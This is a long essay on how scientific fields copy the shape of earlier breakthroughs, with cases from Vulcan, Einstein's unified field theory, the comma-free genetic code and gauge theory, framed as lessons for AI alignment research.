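# When research fields copy the shape of earlier breakthroughs, and what that implies for AI alignment

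## What does it mean to copy the shape of a breakthrough?

Research fields often approach a new problem by giving it the form of one already solved. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley reasoned from the fact that a hollow charged sphere has no electrical influence on anything inside it, just as a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no net gravitational pull on an object within. He suggested that charges therefore act on each other as masses do, with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and he was right. In the nineteenth century, physicists wanted to know why atoms emit and absorb light only at particular frequencies, which show up as spectral lines. They understood how a tuning fork makes a note, so they treated atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the lines for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. This analogy guided research for many years, until quantum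 theory explained the lines in an entirely different way. Both examples appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013).

Here, the earlier success is the *template* and the new problem is the *target*. The *shape* of a problem consists of what researchers look for, the method they use, and what they would accept as a solution. Priestley and the spectroscopists both carried a shape from template to target, and it is not obvious from the outside why one transfer worked and the other didn't. The same question applies to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because many of its research programmes take their shape from physics, biology or machine learning.

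### What there is to copy

The spectroscopists copied the form of a question. They asked what an atom's overtones were, a question that makes sense for a string or a tuning fork. A field can also copy a method, as eighteenth-century physicists did when they tried Newton's mathematics of gravity on electric charge. Or it can copy a standard of success, even with no particular question or method in mind. Many early social scientists expected their subjects to end up as sequences of mathematical equations because the most advanced sciences had.

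That leaves the outward trappings. Copying them is called cargo cult science, after *Cargo Cult Science* (1974), a commencement address by the physicist Richard Feynman at the California Institute of Technology. Feynman described South Sea islanders who had watched aeroplanes land with goods during the war and wanted them back. They built runways, lit fires along the sides, and put a man in a wooden hut with pieces of wood on his head for headphones and sticks of bamboo for antennas, but no planes came. Feynman thought that much of the research in education and psychology was like this.

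His best example is a rat experiment that, by his account, a man named Young ran in 1937. Young built a long corridor with doors on both sides and tried to teach rats to go to the third door along from wherever they started. The rats kept going to the door where they had last found food. Young painted the doors alike, then masked the smell with chemicals, then covered the corridor so that the rats could not steer by the laboratory lights, but they could still find that door by the sound of the floor. They had to learn the task only after he set the corridor in sand. Later experimenters kept running rats through mazes but ignored Young's precautions, which were what made such experiments informative.

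Feynman thought such research usually lacks a kind of honesty. He said researchers should report everything that might make their result invalid, and a theory should get something right beyond the facts that suggested it. The advice is sound, but it doesn't cover every bad copy. The spectroscopists who treated atoms like tuning forks had a real method and real data, and more candour would not have made the comparison correct.

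### Why scientists copy at all

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which made "paradigm" a common word, presents imitation as the way scientists learn their trade, so we shouldn't treat it as a vice. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn gave the name *exemplars* to the concrete solved problems that students meet in laboratories, examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters, and that researchers continue to meet in journals.

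Students often report that they have read a chapter and understood it perfectly but cannot do the problems at the end. Kuhn observed that they get unstuck when they see the new problem as like one they have already solved. He considered even Newton's second law, f = ma, only the sketch of a law, because its form depends on the problem. For a falling body it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), for a simple pendulum mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), and for two coupled oscillators a pair of equations that look like neither of these. Students learn which version to write down by working through examples.

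Kuhn illustrates this with a chain of such borrowings in physics. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb back to its starting height on a second slope of any steepness, and he came to see a pendulum with a tiny bob as the same situation. Christiaan Huygens then wanted to analyse a real pendulum, such as a swinging rod, whose parts lie at different distances from the pivot. He imagined the rod as a collection of Galileo's point-pendulums, joined by bonds that he could dissolve at any instant. If the bonds dissolve at the bottom of the swing, each piece rises to its own height, v²/2g for a piece moving at speed v, but the centre of gravity of all the pieces together can rise only as far as it had fallen. This condition determines the rod's period. For small swings, a uniform rod hanging by its end keeps time with a point-pendulum two-thirds as long.

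Daniel Bernoulli found a way to make water running out of a tank resemble Huygens's rod. If the tank is wide, most of the water hardly moves. In a brief moment, a small mass m of water leaves at speed v through a hole at depth h. This lowers the centre of gravity as much as lowering a mass m by h would. If each particle of that water then flew upward separately, it would reach a height of v²/2g. Ascent must equal descent, so v²/2g = h, and the water leaves at v = √(2gh), the speed a stone would reach after falling the same distance.

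All of these solutions rest on a single law, which physicists of the period stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent." Kuhn argued that this sentence is nearly useless to anyone who has not learned from examples what to count as a descent. The transfers worked because the slopes, the rod and the water all lose very little motion to friction, which is what made Galileo's result true. If the tank had held treacle, Bernoulli's answer would have been wrong, even though the problem would have looked the same. A template's *essential ingredient* is a feature, like low friction here, that made the template succeed and that the target may lack.

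Scientists often rely on exemplars without noticing how. Jed Buchwald, a historian who studied under Kuhn, recalls in *Thomas Kuhn* the lesson that the most characteristic elements of a scientific practice are also the least obvious. Kuhn even advised against seeking a full set of criteria to answer the question "Similar with respect to what?" That advice seems reasonable in an established speciality, where generations of colleagues have tested the resemblances that a student learns to see. But researchers should ask the question when they bring a template into a field where nobody has tried it, because the resemblances have not been tested there.

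### Which likenesses count

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse supplied a vocabulary for this question. Using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes, she sorted the features of a template and its target into three groups. The *positive analogy* consists of the features that, as far as anyone knows, the two share. The *negative analogy* consists of the known differences. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the template that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target, and any new discoveries come from this group.

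One of Hesse's examples was sound and light. Her matches, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists in its entry on analogy, pair loudness with brightness and pitch with colour. A physicist of 1850 might have filled in the comparison like this:

| Sound | Light | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Echoes | Reflections | Positive |
| Loudness | Brightness | Positive |
| Pitch | Colour | Positive |
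| Dies away when a pump removes the air | Still passes when a pump removes the air | Negative |
| Needs a medium to travel in | ? | Neutral |

Physicists generally replaced the question mark with a yes and called the medium the ether. They explained the negative row by saying that the pump removed the air but left the ether behind. After Einstein's theory of relativity, physicists abandoned the ether, and the last row became negative.

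Counting the rows of such a table is a poor way to judge it, because some rows matter more than others. Hesse's comparison of the earth and the moon, which Bartha (2015) reproduces in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, shows why. Both are spheres, but the earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none. The earth has people, and the question is whether the moon has them too. There is one similarity and one difference, but people need air, so the difference settles the matter. Hesse therefore required that no essential feature of the template be among the known differences, where "essential" means roughly that it bears causally on the features the two things share.

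The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the fair objection that what counts as essential depends on what one wants to infer. Early theorists of heat, for example, borrowed heavily from the flow of fluids, and the total amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows. Hesse held that the discovery that heat can turn into work made the analogy unacceptable. That seems right for a steam engine. But when heat leaks through a brick wall, it does no work, so the total stays the same and the borrowed equations still give good answers.

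People don't naturally choose templates by their essential ingredients, either. In one experiment that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry reviews, participants had to make up a persuasive analogy for a scenario whose underlying structure matched that of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it didn't. Experts get better at spotting shared structure within their own domain, but a template from another discipline lies outside that domain.

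### Analogies and the facts behind them

The philosopher of science John Norton goes further than Hesse. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he argues that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. He thinks an analogy is as good as the particular facts that support it, and that the way to improve on a doubtful one is to learn more about those facts.

Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and then grow and join it, just as sunrise on earth lights the peaks before the plains. He concluded that the moon has mountains. Some points appeared more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter ahead of the edge, and from that distance he calculated a height of four miles for the tallest. The moon also has broad dark depressions that look like seas, but they contain no water. The two resemblances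 to the earth are about equally strong. But the inference to mountains rested on a fact about light, that any uneven opaque body casts such shadows when lit from one side, and nobody had a comparable fact about water on the moon.

Engineers already work the way Norton recommends. The Reynolds analogy is the idea that a fluid in a pipe loses heat to the wall by the same mechanism by which it loses momentum to friction. Heat transfer is hard to measure, so it would be useful to calculate it from friction, which is easy to measure. The equation is f/8 = St, where the friction factor f measures the loss of momentum and the Stanton number St measures the rate of heat transfer. Engineers judged the analogy by taking measurements rather than by weighing similarities against differences. They found that the equation holds roughly for turbulent gases but fails for smooth flow and for turbulent liquids.

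Paul Bartha, whose more elaborate theory of analogy Norton criticises, concedes Norton's main point, calling him "surely right" that analogical reasoning has no universal formal schema (Bartha 2020). The harder problem for Norton is what to do before anybody has the facts. At that stage, an analogy can make a conclusion worth investigating without making it probable. Benjamin Franklin needed only enough to justify a trial. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and noted that metal points attract laboratory electricity. He admitted that he did not know whether they attract lightning, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made."

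### A working test

We can apply these ideas to the cases that follow by asking three questions. This test is new here, though its parts are borrowed, and neither Hesse nor Norton proposed it.

1. Does the target contain the template's essential ingredient?
2. Is there *feedback*, meaning evidence that tells researchers, soon and reliably, whether an attempt is working?
3. Did anybody check the transfer early, on something small?

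The Reynolds analogy does well on the last two questions, so engineers could find out where the answer to the first is yes. The ether does badly, because the missing ingredient was the medium itself, and for a long time physicists had no experiment sensitive enough to show that it was missing.

The test is rough. Researchers sometimes learn which ingredient was essential only when a copy fails. A small check can also mislead them if the small case has that ingredient and the full-sized one lacks it. Feedback is also less automatic than it sounds, because researchers may judge good evidence by how closely it resembles a famous result. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later measurements rose gradually instead of going straight to the right number, because experimenters who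 got a value well above Millikan's looked for a mistake, while those who got one close to his did not look so hard.

### The trouble with remembered cases

Any argument from the history of science is subject to selection by outcome, because people remember the imitations that worked and a few spectacular failures. Imitations that were quietly abandoned leave little trace, so nobody can say what share succeed. Kuhn opened *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* with a related warning, that a picture of science based on the finished achievements in textbooks is about as trustworthy as a picture of a national culture based on a tourist brochure.

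Hindsight also makes the right analogy look obvious and the wrong one look foolish. Logic handbooks warn against "false analogy", but Norton points out that their amusing examples look false only because the reader already knows the answer. The warning would have been little use to a physicist of the early nineteenth century, since the analogies suggesting that light needs a medium and that heat is a fluid were strong on the evidence then available. A bad template may also never be discovered, because researchers who have absorbed it collect only the kind of data that fit it.

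History is still useful, but cases that began from the same template and ended differently are more informative than isolated triumphs. Galileo's mountains and seas are one such pair. Neptune and Vulcan are another, since astronomers used the same reasoning to predict both planets by calculation, but only Neptune exists. It is also fairer to answer the three questions with what people knew at the time, using what they wrote before the result came in. People disagree about how far a researcher's sense that an insight is compelling can stand in for such evidence.

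### AI alignment and its missing exemplars

*AI alignment* is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people checking them. Those more capable systems cause most of the difficulty. Researchers run experiments on the AI systems they have, but they are arguing by analogy when they apply the results to a system whose work no person can reliably check. If the analogy is wrong, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

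People in AI alignment often describe their field as pre-paradigmatic, an idea that comes from Kuhn. In his account, several schools compete in a young field until a notable achievement reduces their number, usually to one. The members of the remaining school then take the foundations for granted and solve puzzles. In 1969 Kuhn corrected this account, saying that the competing schools also have paradigms, but not the kind that lets researchers identify challenging puzzles, provides clues to solving them and makes success more or less certain for a clever practitioner.

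Alignment fits that description fairly well. Some of its researchers prove theorems about idealised agents, some study the inner workings of neural networks, and others train and test current models, and they disagree about which of this work bears on the problem at all. Alignment has no solved problem for students to start with, like the inclined plane or the pendulum in mechanics, that the whole field would accept as a small version of the real one. Students therefore take exemplars from physics, biology or machine learning, where the essential ingredients may be different.

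## When has copying a celebrated success led researchers astray?

The researchers in these three cases were among the best in their fields, and the successes they copied were real. Urbain Le Verrier had located a planet by calculation, Albert Einstein had found the equations of gravity, and codebreakers had read secret messages by studying their patterns.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus, which William Herschel had discovered in 1781, strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicts. Science News' *Trust in gravity isn’t always the best astronomy policy* recounts the explanations they considered. Alexis Bouvard, who had published an analysis of the orbit, suspected that an unseen body was pulling on the planet. George Biddell Airy thought that Newton's law might fail at great distances. Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England trusted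 the law and used the irregularities to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be. Le Verrier sent his answer to Johann Galle, who found Neptune on 23 September 1846, within a degree of the calculated position. The German astronomer Johann Encke told Le Verrier that the discovery was "the most outstanding conceivable proof of the validity of universal gravitation".

Le Verrier then returned to Mercury, which had troubled him for years. According to *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016), Mercury had crossed the face of the sun in 1845 within 16 seconds of the time he had computed. The American astronomer who timed it was delighted, but Le Verrier thought the error so bad that he stopped publication of his tables while they were being typeset.

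Le Verrier published his full analysis of Mercury's orbit in 1859. The orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point nearest the sun, moves slowly round the sun because the other planets pull on Mercury. He calculated that those pulls should move it 527 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), but it was moving 38 arcseconds more than that. In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb corrected the excess to 43, which is also the modern figure. The excess alone would take about three million years to carry the perihelion once round the sun.

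Le Verrier again kept Newton's law and looked for missing matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. He thought a ring of small bodies was more likely than a single planet. A planet at 0.17 of the earth's distance from the sun would need about as much mass as Mercury and would outshine it, so somebody should have noticed it during a total eclipse.

The calculation for Neptune worked because Newton's law is almost exact at Uranus's distance from the sun, so any sizeable discrepancy had to come from unseen matter. The law is less exact closer to the sun. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, adds 43 arcseconds a century to the motion of Mercury's perihelion, 8.6 to that of Venus and 3.8 to that of the earth. *The Mercury Puzzle* (Whitmore, 2026) puts the effect at Uranus at no more than about a hundredth of an arcsecond. Newton's law was therefore not accurate enough at Mercury for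 Le Verrier's method to work, but he had no way to know that in 1859.

Le Verrier had an apparent success in December 1859, when Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor with a small observatory, wrote to him that he had watched a round spot cross the sun the previous March. Le Verrier visited him unannounced and, according to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, demanded to know how anybody could time a planet to the second with a watch that showed only minutes. Lescarbault showed him a pendulum and explained that, as a doctor, he was used to counting pulses. Le Verrier left convinced, and in less than a week he had calculated an orbit of just under 20 days. By February 1860 the planet had a name, Vulcan, although Lescarbault's spot was too small to account for all of Mercury's extra motion.

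The orbit implied that Vulcan would cross the sun two to four times a year. Another astronomer predicted a crossing for the spring of 1860, but observers in Victoria, Sydney and Madras looked for it and saw nothing. Observers also failed to find Vulcan during eclipses in 1860, 1868 and 1869. In *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet* (Nautilus, 2016), Thomas Levenson, who wrote a book about the search, counts a dozen or more claimed discoveries over two decades, but nobody managed to repeat any of them.

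James Craig Watson, an experienced discoverer of asteroids, made the best-known claim to have seen Vulcan, during the American eclipse of July 1878. He had less than three minutes of darkness and a telescope without proper scales, so he marked the positions of two reddish stars in pencil on cardboard circles. He later announced that both were new planets. Lewis Swift, observing from Denver, also reported unfamiliar objects, but their positions didn't match Watson's after both men corrected their figures. If both men were right, they had found four planets, but more likely they had found none. Watson's rival Christian Peters argued that Watson had seen two ordinary stars in the constellation Cancer, and this explanation has held up. Watson spent the last year of his life and several thousand dollars on an underground telescope meant to show Vulcan in daylight. His successor completed the telescope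 but never saw any stars through it.

Lick Observatory in California settled the question of a planet inside Mercury's orbit with cameras built for the search. After poor weather at the eclipses of 1901 and 1905, the cameras recorded 300 stars at the eclipse of 1908, and astronomers identified every one as a known star. But Mercury's extra motion remained unexplained until November 1915, when Einstein calculated 43 arcseconds a century from his new theory without adjusting anything to fit.

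### Why astronomers did not suspect the law

The evidence astronomers had did not clearly show that they should have doubted Newton sooner. The philosopher George Smith observes in *Closing the Loop* that calculation and observation disagreed somewhere for nearly all of the two centuries after Newton published his theory. Any prediction of a planet's position assumes that no forces are at work beyond those in the calculation, so astronomers treated a disagreement as a sign that they had left something out. They looked for a physical source, expected it to have other effects they could check, added it to the calculation, and moved on to the next disagreement, which was usually smaller. This routine worked many times, most famously in the discovery of Neptune.

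The alternatives to Newton's law were also poor. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. That fit Mercury's motion but got the moon's wrong. Two years later Hugo von Seeliger suggested clouds of fine particles around the sun, which satisfied Newcomb that Newton's law could be saved. Levenson points out that even Einstein started from the conflict between Newton's gravity and his own special theory of relativity, not from Mercury, though he was already hoping in 1907 that a new theory would explain Mercury as well.

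According to Science News, the cosmologist Ofer Lahav and the philosopher Michela Massimi conclude that it is never clear in advance whether to explain an anomaly by adding an unseen object or by changing a law. Always suspecting the law would have failed with Uranus, whose orbit was being disturbed by an undiscovered planet, Neptune. It would have failed again in the 1920s, when energy seemed to go missing in a kind of radioactive decay and some physicists were ready to give up the conservation of energy. An unknown particle, the neutrino, was carrying the energy away.

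Le Verrier's Vulcan hypothesis was reasonable in 1859. It became harder to defend each time astronomers searched during an eclipse and found nothing, because Vulcan never showed the independent effects that Smith describes. The search at least gave good feedback, since astronomers could not have kept missing a large planet through many clear eclipses. Most of them had lost interest long before they had a better theory.

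### Einstein's unified field theory

General relativity treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. In November 1915, Einstein completed its field equations, which describe how matter and energy produce that curvature. He then spent at least three decades looking for a *unified field theory*, which would describe gravity and electromagnetism with one set of equations. He also hoped that particles such as electrons would emerge as solutions of those equations, and that the theory would replace quantum mechanics, which he considered incomplete.

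Einstein copied what he took to be the method behind his greatest success. In a lecture at Oxford in 1933, he said that "nature is the realisation of the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas". He argued that a theorist should choose a kind of mathematical object, find the simplest equations it can satisfy, and use experience mainly to check the result. He offered general relativity as proof that this works.

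When he was younger, Einstein distrusted mathematical beauty as a guide to physics. In 1912 the physicist Max Abraham published an elegant theory of gravity, and Einstein complained to a friend that it came from "nothing but considerations of mathematical beauty". He admitted that its formulas had fooled him too, for 14 days. John Norton traces how Einstein later changed his mind in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas* (2000).

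The main evidence is a notebook that Einstein kept in Zurich in 1912 and 1913, while he was working with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. He wanted equations that met two physical demands, reducing to Newton's law where gravity is weak and conserving energy and momentum, and a mathematical one called *general covariance*, which means that the equations keep the same form whatever coordinates are used for space and time. The notebook shows him going back and forth, building an expression to meet one set of demands and testing it against the other. For example, he derived an energy conservation law from the physics of moving masses, then checked its covariance and wrote "Stimmt" ("correct") at the bottom of the page.

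When Einstein tried the same thing with the field equations, the two sets of demands appeared to conflict. He wrote down equations he would publish three years later, but rejected them because he mistakenly thought they failed the physical tests. In 1913 he and Grossmann published different equations, which met the physical demands but were not generally covariant. By the autumn of 1915 he had found serious faults in them. He went back to the covariant equations and finished the theory in a month, with the mathematician David Hilbert close behind him.

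Historians disagree about how Einstein reached his final theory. Norton thinks mathematics guided the last month of work, and that Einstein drew an honest lesson from it when he concluded that he had lost almost three years, and nearly his priority, by not trusting the mathematics in 1913. Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn, who also studied the notebook, call Einstein's later account "highly misleading" in *Arch and scaffold* (Physics Today, 2015). They argue that he used the physics of the 1913 theory as scaffolding for the final one.

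Einstein had copied part of that scaffolding from electromagnetism, the model for his 1913 theory. An electrostatic field is the gradient of a potential, or the rate at which the potential changes from place to place, and he defined the gravitational field in the same way. In November 1915 he called this definition "a fateful prejudice" and replaced its single term with a sum of three. Putting the new definition into the old framework led him to the equations he had rejected in Zurich.

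He still had to correct them. On 4 November he proposed

R_im = −κT_im

and on 25 November he arrived at

G_im = −κ(T_im − ½g_im T).

G_im describes curvature, and R_im is one part of it. T_im is the energy and momentum of matter, T is a single number computed from T_im, g_im describes the geometry of space and time, and κ is proportional to Newton's gravitational constant. The extra term containing T allowed the equations to hold in all coordinates without a doubtful assumption about what matter is made of. According to Janssen and Renn, the conservation of energy and momentum gave Einstein a strong independent reason to add the term.

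They concede that the evidence doesn't settle whether the new definition or the return to covariance came first, and they think Einstein needed both, so they disagree with Norton less than it seems. Everyone who has worked through the notebook finds that Einstein used physics and mathematics to check each other, but his later recollections omit this. In 1918 he told a friend that the search had taught him to build theories on "generalizable facts". In his autobiography of 1949 he wrote that no collection of facts could have led to such equations, and in 1954 he wrote that only a purely formal principle could. Van Dongen (2020), in *The Epistemic Virtues of the Virtuous Theorist*, compares these statements and argues that Einstein revised his own history, knowingly or not, partly to justify the work he was then doing.

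The revised history has persisted. Smolin (2015), in *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity*, calls it a myth that beautiful mathematics led Einstein to the theory. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (van Dongen, 2021) shows that string theorists and their critics both claim him as a model.

Unified field theory had little to put in the place of the physical checks. With gravity, Einstein had Newton's law to recover and Mercury's 43 arcseconds to explain. He had no comparable measurement of a link between gravity and electromagnetism. He knew perfectly well how to use such a fact when he had one. In 1918 Hermann Weyl sent him an ingenious unification of the two forces, and Einstein praised the mathematics and rejected the theory at once. It implied that the rate of an atomic clock depends on where the clock has been, in which case atoms could not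 emit light at the sharp frequencies that physicists observe. (Weyl's mathematical device later became central to particle physics, in a different role.)

No observation ever ended the programme. Einstein tried adding a fifth dimension and replacing curvature with a kind of twisting. According to Van Dongen, he greeted each new set of equations as wonderfully simple, then dropped it when it failed to produce the particles he wanted. In the Oxford lecture he presented "semivectors", the simplest fields after ordinary vectors, as a natural description of electrons and protons and as an example of what his method could do. The result turned out to be spurious, and he soon gave it up. He could tell that each attempt had failed, but not whether the method was at fault. Robert Oppenheimer called him "completely cuckoo" and thought he was wasting his time.

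*Field equations in teleparallel spacetime*, a study of Einstein's twisted-space attempt, accepts that his convictions about method went back to his work on gravity, but explains the attempt more by what his chosen mathematics allowed and ruled out.

Norton has two objections to the method itself. The first is that successful theories look simple partly because mathematicians keep improving the notation until they do. Quantum mechanics was clumsy for a quarter of a century, and then had several competing formulations, before it had a natural mathematical framework. The second is a selection effect. If some true theories are simple to write down and others are not, physicists will find the simple ones first, and their textbooks will make it look as though true theories tend to be simple. This second objection seems especially damaging in Einstein's case, because he was relying mainly on one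 theory, the one that had worked.

### The genetic code as a cipher

In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick described DNA as a double helix that carries a long sequence of four chemical bases. Proteins are chains of 20 standard kinds of amino acid. The physicist George Gamow read the paper and wondered how a sequence of four bases could specify a sequence of 20 amino acids. The science writer Carl Zimmer recounts that Gamow realised this was a cryptography problem.

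The person who designs a cipher picks a rule that lets the recipient read the message without ambiguity, so a codebreaker can get a long way by asking which rules would make sense. Gamow and several others asked the same question about DNA. They also copied a standard of success, and thought that a good rule ought to produce the number 20, which is the number of standard amino acids in proteins.

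One example is Gamow's model of protein synthesis, submitted in October 1953, which Stegmann (2016) identifies as the first based on the double helix. Gamow imagined amino acids fitting into diamond-shaped hollows along the DNA, with a base at each corner of a hollow. Two of the four bases are partners across the helix, and since A pairs only with T and C only with G, there are 2 possible pairs. The other two can be any of the four bases. If their order does not matter, they can match in 4 ways and differ in 6, for a total of 10. That gives 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of hollow.

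But neighbouring hollows share bases, so each amino acid would restrict which ones could come next. In a fully overlapping triplet code, two neighbouring amino acids depend on only four bases, so at most 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 different pairs are possible, while 20 amino acids can form 400. In 1957 Sydney Brenner used the protein sequences then known to rule out every overlapping triplet code, a test that *How the genetic code was cracked* (2011) calls clever.

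Crick had meanwhile been working on codes that do not overlap, with John Griffith and Leslie Orgel. These have a difficulty of their own, because the cell has to know where each triplet begins. CATCAT contains CAT twice, but a reader who starts one letter late gets ATC. In *Codes Without Commas* (1957), the three proposed that only some triplets mean anything, and that a reader who starts in the wrong place never meets one that does. The limit on the number of meaningful triplets takes three steps to work out:

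1. Four bases in three positions make 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 triplets.
2. AAA, CCC, GGG and TTT cannot be meaningful. Two copies of AAA in a row make AAAAAA, which reads as AAA from the wrong starting points as well. That leaves 60.
3. The 60 fall into sets of three that are rotations of one another, such as CAT, ATC and TCA. Since CATCAT contains the other two, only one from each set can be meaningful. Dividing 60 by 3 gives 20.

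This proves that a code can have at most 20 triplets, and a code with exactly 20 is easy to build. If the bases are numbered from 1 to 4, the code can consist of every triplet whose middle number is larger than the first and at least as large as the third. There are 2 such triplets with a 2 in the middle, 6 with a 3 and 12 with a 4, which makes 20. Reading from one letter late gives a triplet that isn't in the code, because its middle number is no larger than its first. Reading from two letters late does too, because the middle number is then smaller than the third.

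The argument is lovely, but Crick, Griffith and Orgel warned that their assumptions were too shaky to inspire much confidence. They said they published it because it gave the number 20 neatly from plausible physical ideas. Gamow's scheme had also given exactly 20, and the two schemes could not both be right, which should have made everybody more suspicious of that kind of evidence.

No one designed the genetic code to be tidy. A cell starts reading at a definite place and counts off the bases in threes, so it doesn't need a code that makes sense from only one starting point. The number 20 doesn't follow from the arithmetic of triplets either. Crick later suggested that the code was a frozen accident, which evolution could hardly change once every protein depended on it. Hayes notes in *Ode to the Code* that people have always resisted this idea, and that some organisms do use slightly different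 codes. Natural selection may therefore have improved the code, but that is very different from a designer choosing the most elegant rule.

Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei exposed the mistake in 1961 with an experiment that did not draw on codebreaking. At the US National Institutes of Health, they broke open bacteria to get an extract that could still make protein, and added artificial RNA to it. RNA is the working copy of a gene, and it has the base U where DNA has T. Their RNA contained only U. They used radioactive labels to see which amino acids ended up in protein, and found that the extract was making chains of a single amino acid, phenylalanine.

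The comma-free code forbids four triplets, including UUU, which was the first word anyone read. Evidence that the words are three letters long came only at the end of the year, when Crick, Brenner and two colleagues added and removed bases in the genes of a virus. But reading UUU had already ruled out the comma-free code, because the argument against AAA applies to a repeated letter in words of any length. The title of Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong* describes the comma-free code. By the later 1960s biologists knew what all 64 triplets mean. Sixty-one stand for amino acids, most of which have more than one triplet, and the other three mark the end of a protein.

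The wrong schemes had some value. Zimmer credits Gamow with prompting other researchers to work on the code, and Brenner's test ruled out a whole family of possible codes. The schemes probably did little harm, because biochemists such as Nirenberg did not have to wait for the theorists.

### Shannon's warning

Gamow's debt to cryptography is well documented, but the debt to information theory is much less clear. Claude Shannon founded that subject in 1948 with a mathematical theory of how much information a channel can carry and how to protect a message from noise. Biologists soon adopted its vocabulary, but the derivation of 20 triplets uses only counting and none of Shannon's theorems. In a lecture published in 1958, Crick defined "information" as the exact sequence of bases or amino acids, which is not Shannon's measure. Some of the influence ran from biology to mathematics, since the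 mathematician Solomon Golomb and his colleagues took up comma-free codes and published a general theory of them in 1958.

Shannon had objected to this kind of borrowing a year before Crick's scheme. In *The Bandwagon*, a one-page editorial of March 1956, he wrote that information theory had become a fashion, and that its importance had perhaps been exaggerated beyond its real accomplishments. He listed biology, psychology, linguistics and economics among the fields applying it, but did not mention the genetic code. He argued that the core of information theory is a branch of mathematics built to answer the questions of communication engineers, which are not necessarily the ones that matter in psychology or economics.

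He expected many of the concepts to prove useful in other fields. But he said that establishing an application requires "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification", not just translating words into a new domain. He was just as strict with his own colleagues, whom he asked to publish fewer and better papers, and only after careful criticism from themselves and others.

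## Did particle physics stall by repeating the moves that built the Standard Model?

Particle physics is a harder case than Vulcan or the comma-free code, because copying earlier successes worked very well for about 20 years. By the mid-1970s, physicists had assembled the *Standard Model*, a theory of all the known elementary particles and every force between them except gravity. Theorists have since used similar ideas to predict many particles beyond the model, but experimenters have not found any of them.

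### The copies that worked

The first template was electromagnetism. Quantum theory describes an electron by a wave, ψ. Shifting the wave's phase (its position in its cycle) by the same angle α everywhere makes no measurable difference. If the angle varies from place to place, however, the wave's rate of change, ∂ψ, picks up an extra term:

∂(eⁱᵅψ) = eⁱᵅ(∂ψ + i(∂α)ψ)

A physicist can remove it by replacing ∂ψ with (∂ − ieA)ψ, where e is the electron's charge and A is a new field that shifts by (∂α)/e whenever the phase shifts by α. The two changes cancel, and A turns out to be the electromagnetic field. Physicists call this freedom to choose the phase separately at each place a *gauge symmetry*.

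*Conservation of Isotopic Spin and Isotopic Gauge Invariance* (Yang and Mills, 1954) applied the same reasoning to protons and neutrons. These have almost the same mass, and the nuclear force acts on them almost equally, so physicists treated them as two states of one particle and spoke of rotating one into the other. Yang and Mills wanted to allow a different rotation at each place. That required three new fields, whose particles have charges of +1, −1 and 0. Unlike photons, the particles of light, these particles act directly on one another, because the result of two rotations depends on their order. *Yang-Mills redux* quotes Yang's later remark that he and Mills had been "generalizing Maxwell's theory".

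When Yang presented the work at Princeton in February 1954, Wolfgang Pauli asked him what mass the new particles had, and Yang said they did not know. Pauli had worked out a similar theory and was worried about the same point. Giving the particles a mass would add a term proportional to A², where A is the field that carries the force. The theory's symmetry forbids this term because it changes whenever A shifts. Electromagnetism avoids the problem because photons have no mass. But a force whose carrier has mass m reaches only about ħ/mc, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. The nuclear force fades within a few millionths of a billionth of a metre, so its carrier should have a mass. *Yang-Mills for historians and philosophers* calls this problem the "Pauli snag", and it made the 1954 theory unusable as it stood.

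Physicists found the repair by copying again, this time from superconductivity, in which a cold metal carries current without resistance. A magnetic field penetrates only about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre into a superconductor, as though the photons inside had mass. In the 1957 theory of superconductivity, electrons form pairs that all take the same phase, even though the equations treat every phase alike. Physicists call this *spontaneous symmetry breaking*. Around 1960 Yoichiro Nambu proposed that empty space might be in a similar state, and that particles might get their masses from it.

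Nambu's idea seemed to have a similar defect. Jeffrey Goldstone argued that breaking a symmetry in this way produces massless particles of another kind, which nobody had seen. But Philip Anderson pointed out in 1963 that superconductors contain no such particles. The next year, Peter Higgs and two groups of physicists showed how a theory of elementary particles could avoid them too. A massless particle like the photon can vibrate in two independent directions, while a massive one can vibrate in three. Goldstone's particle supplies the third direction, so the two unwanted massless particles combine into one particle with mass. The simplest version of this *Higgs mechanism* also leaves one extra particle, the Higgs boson.

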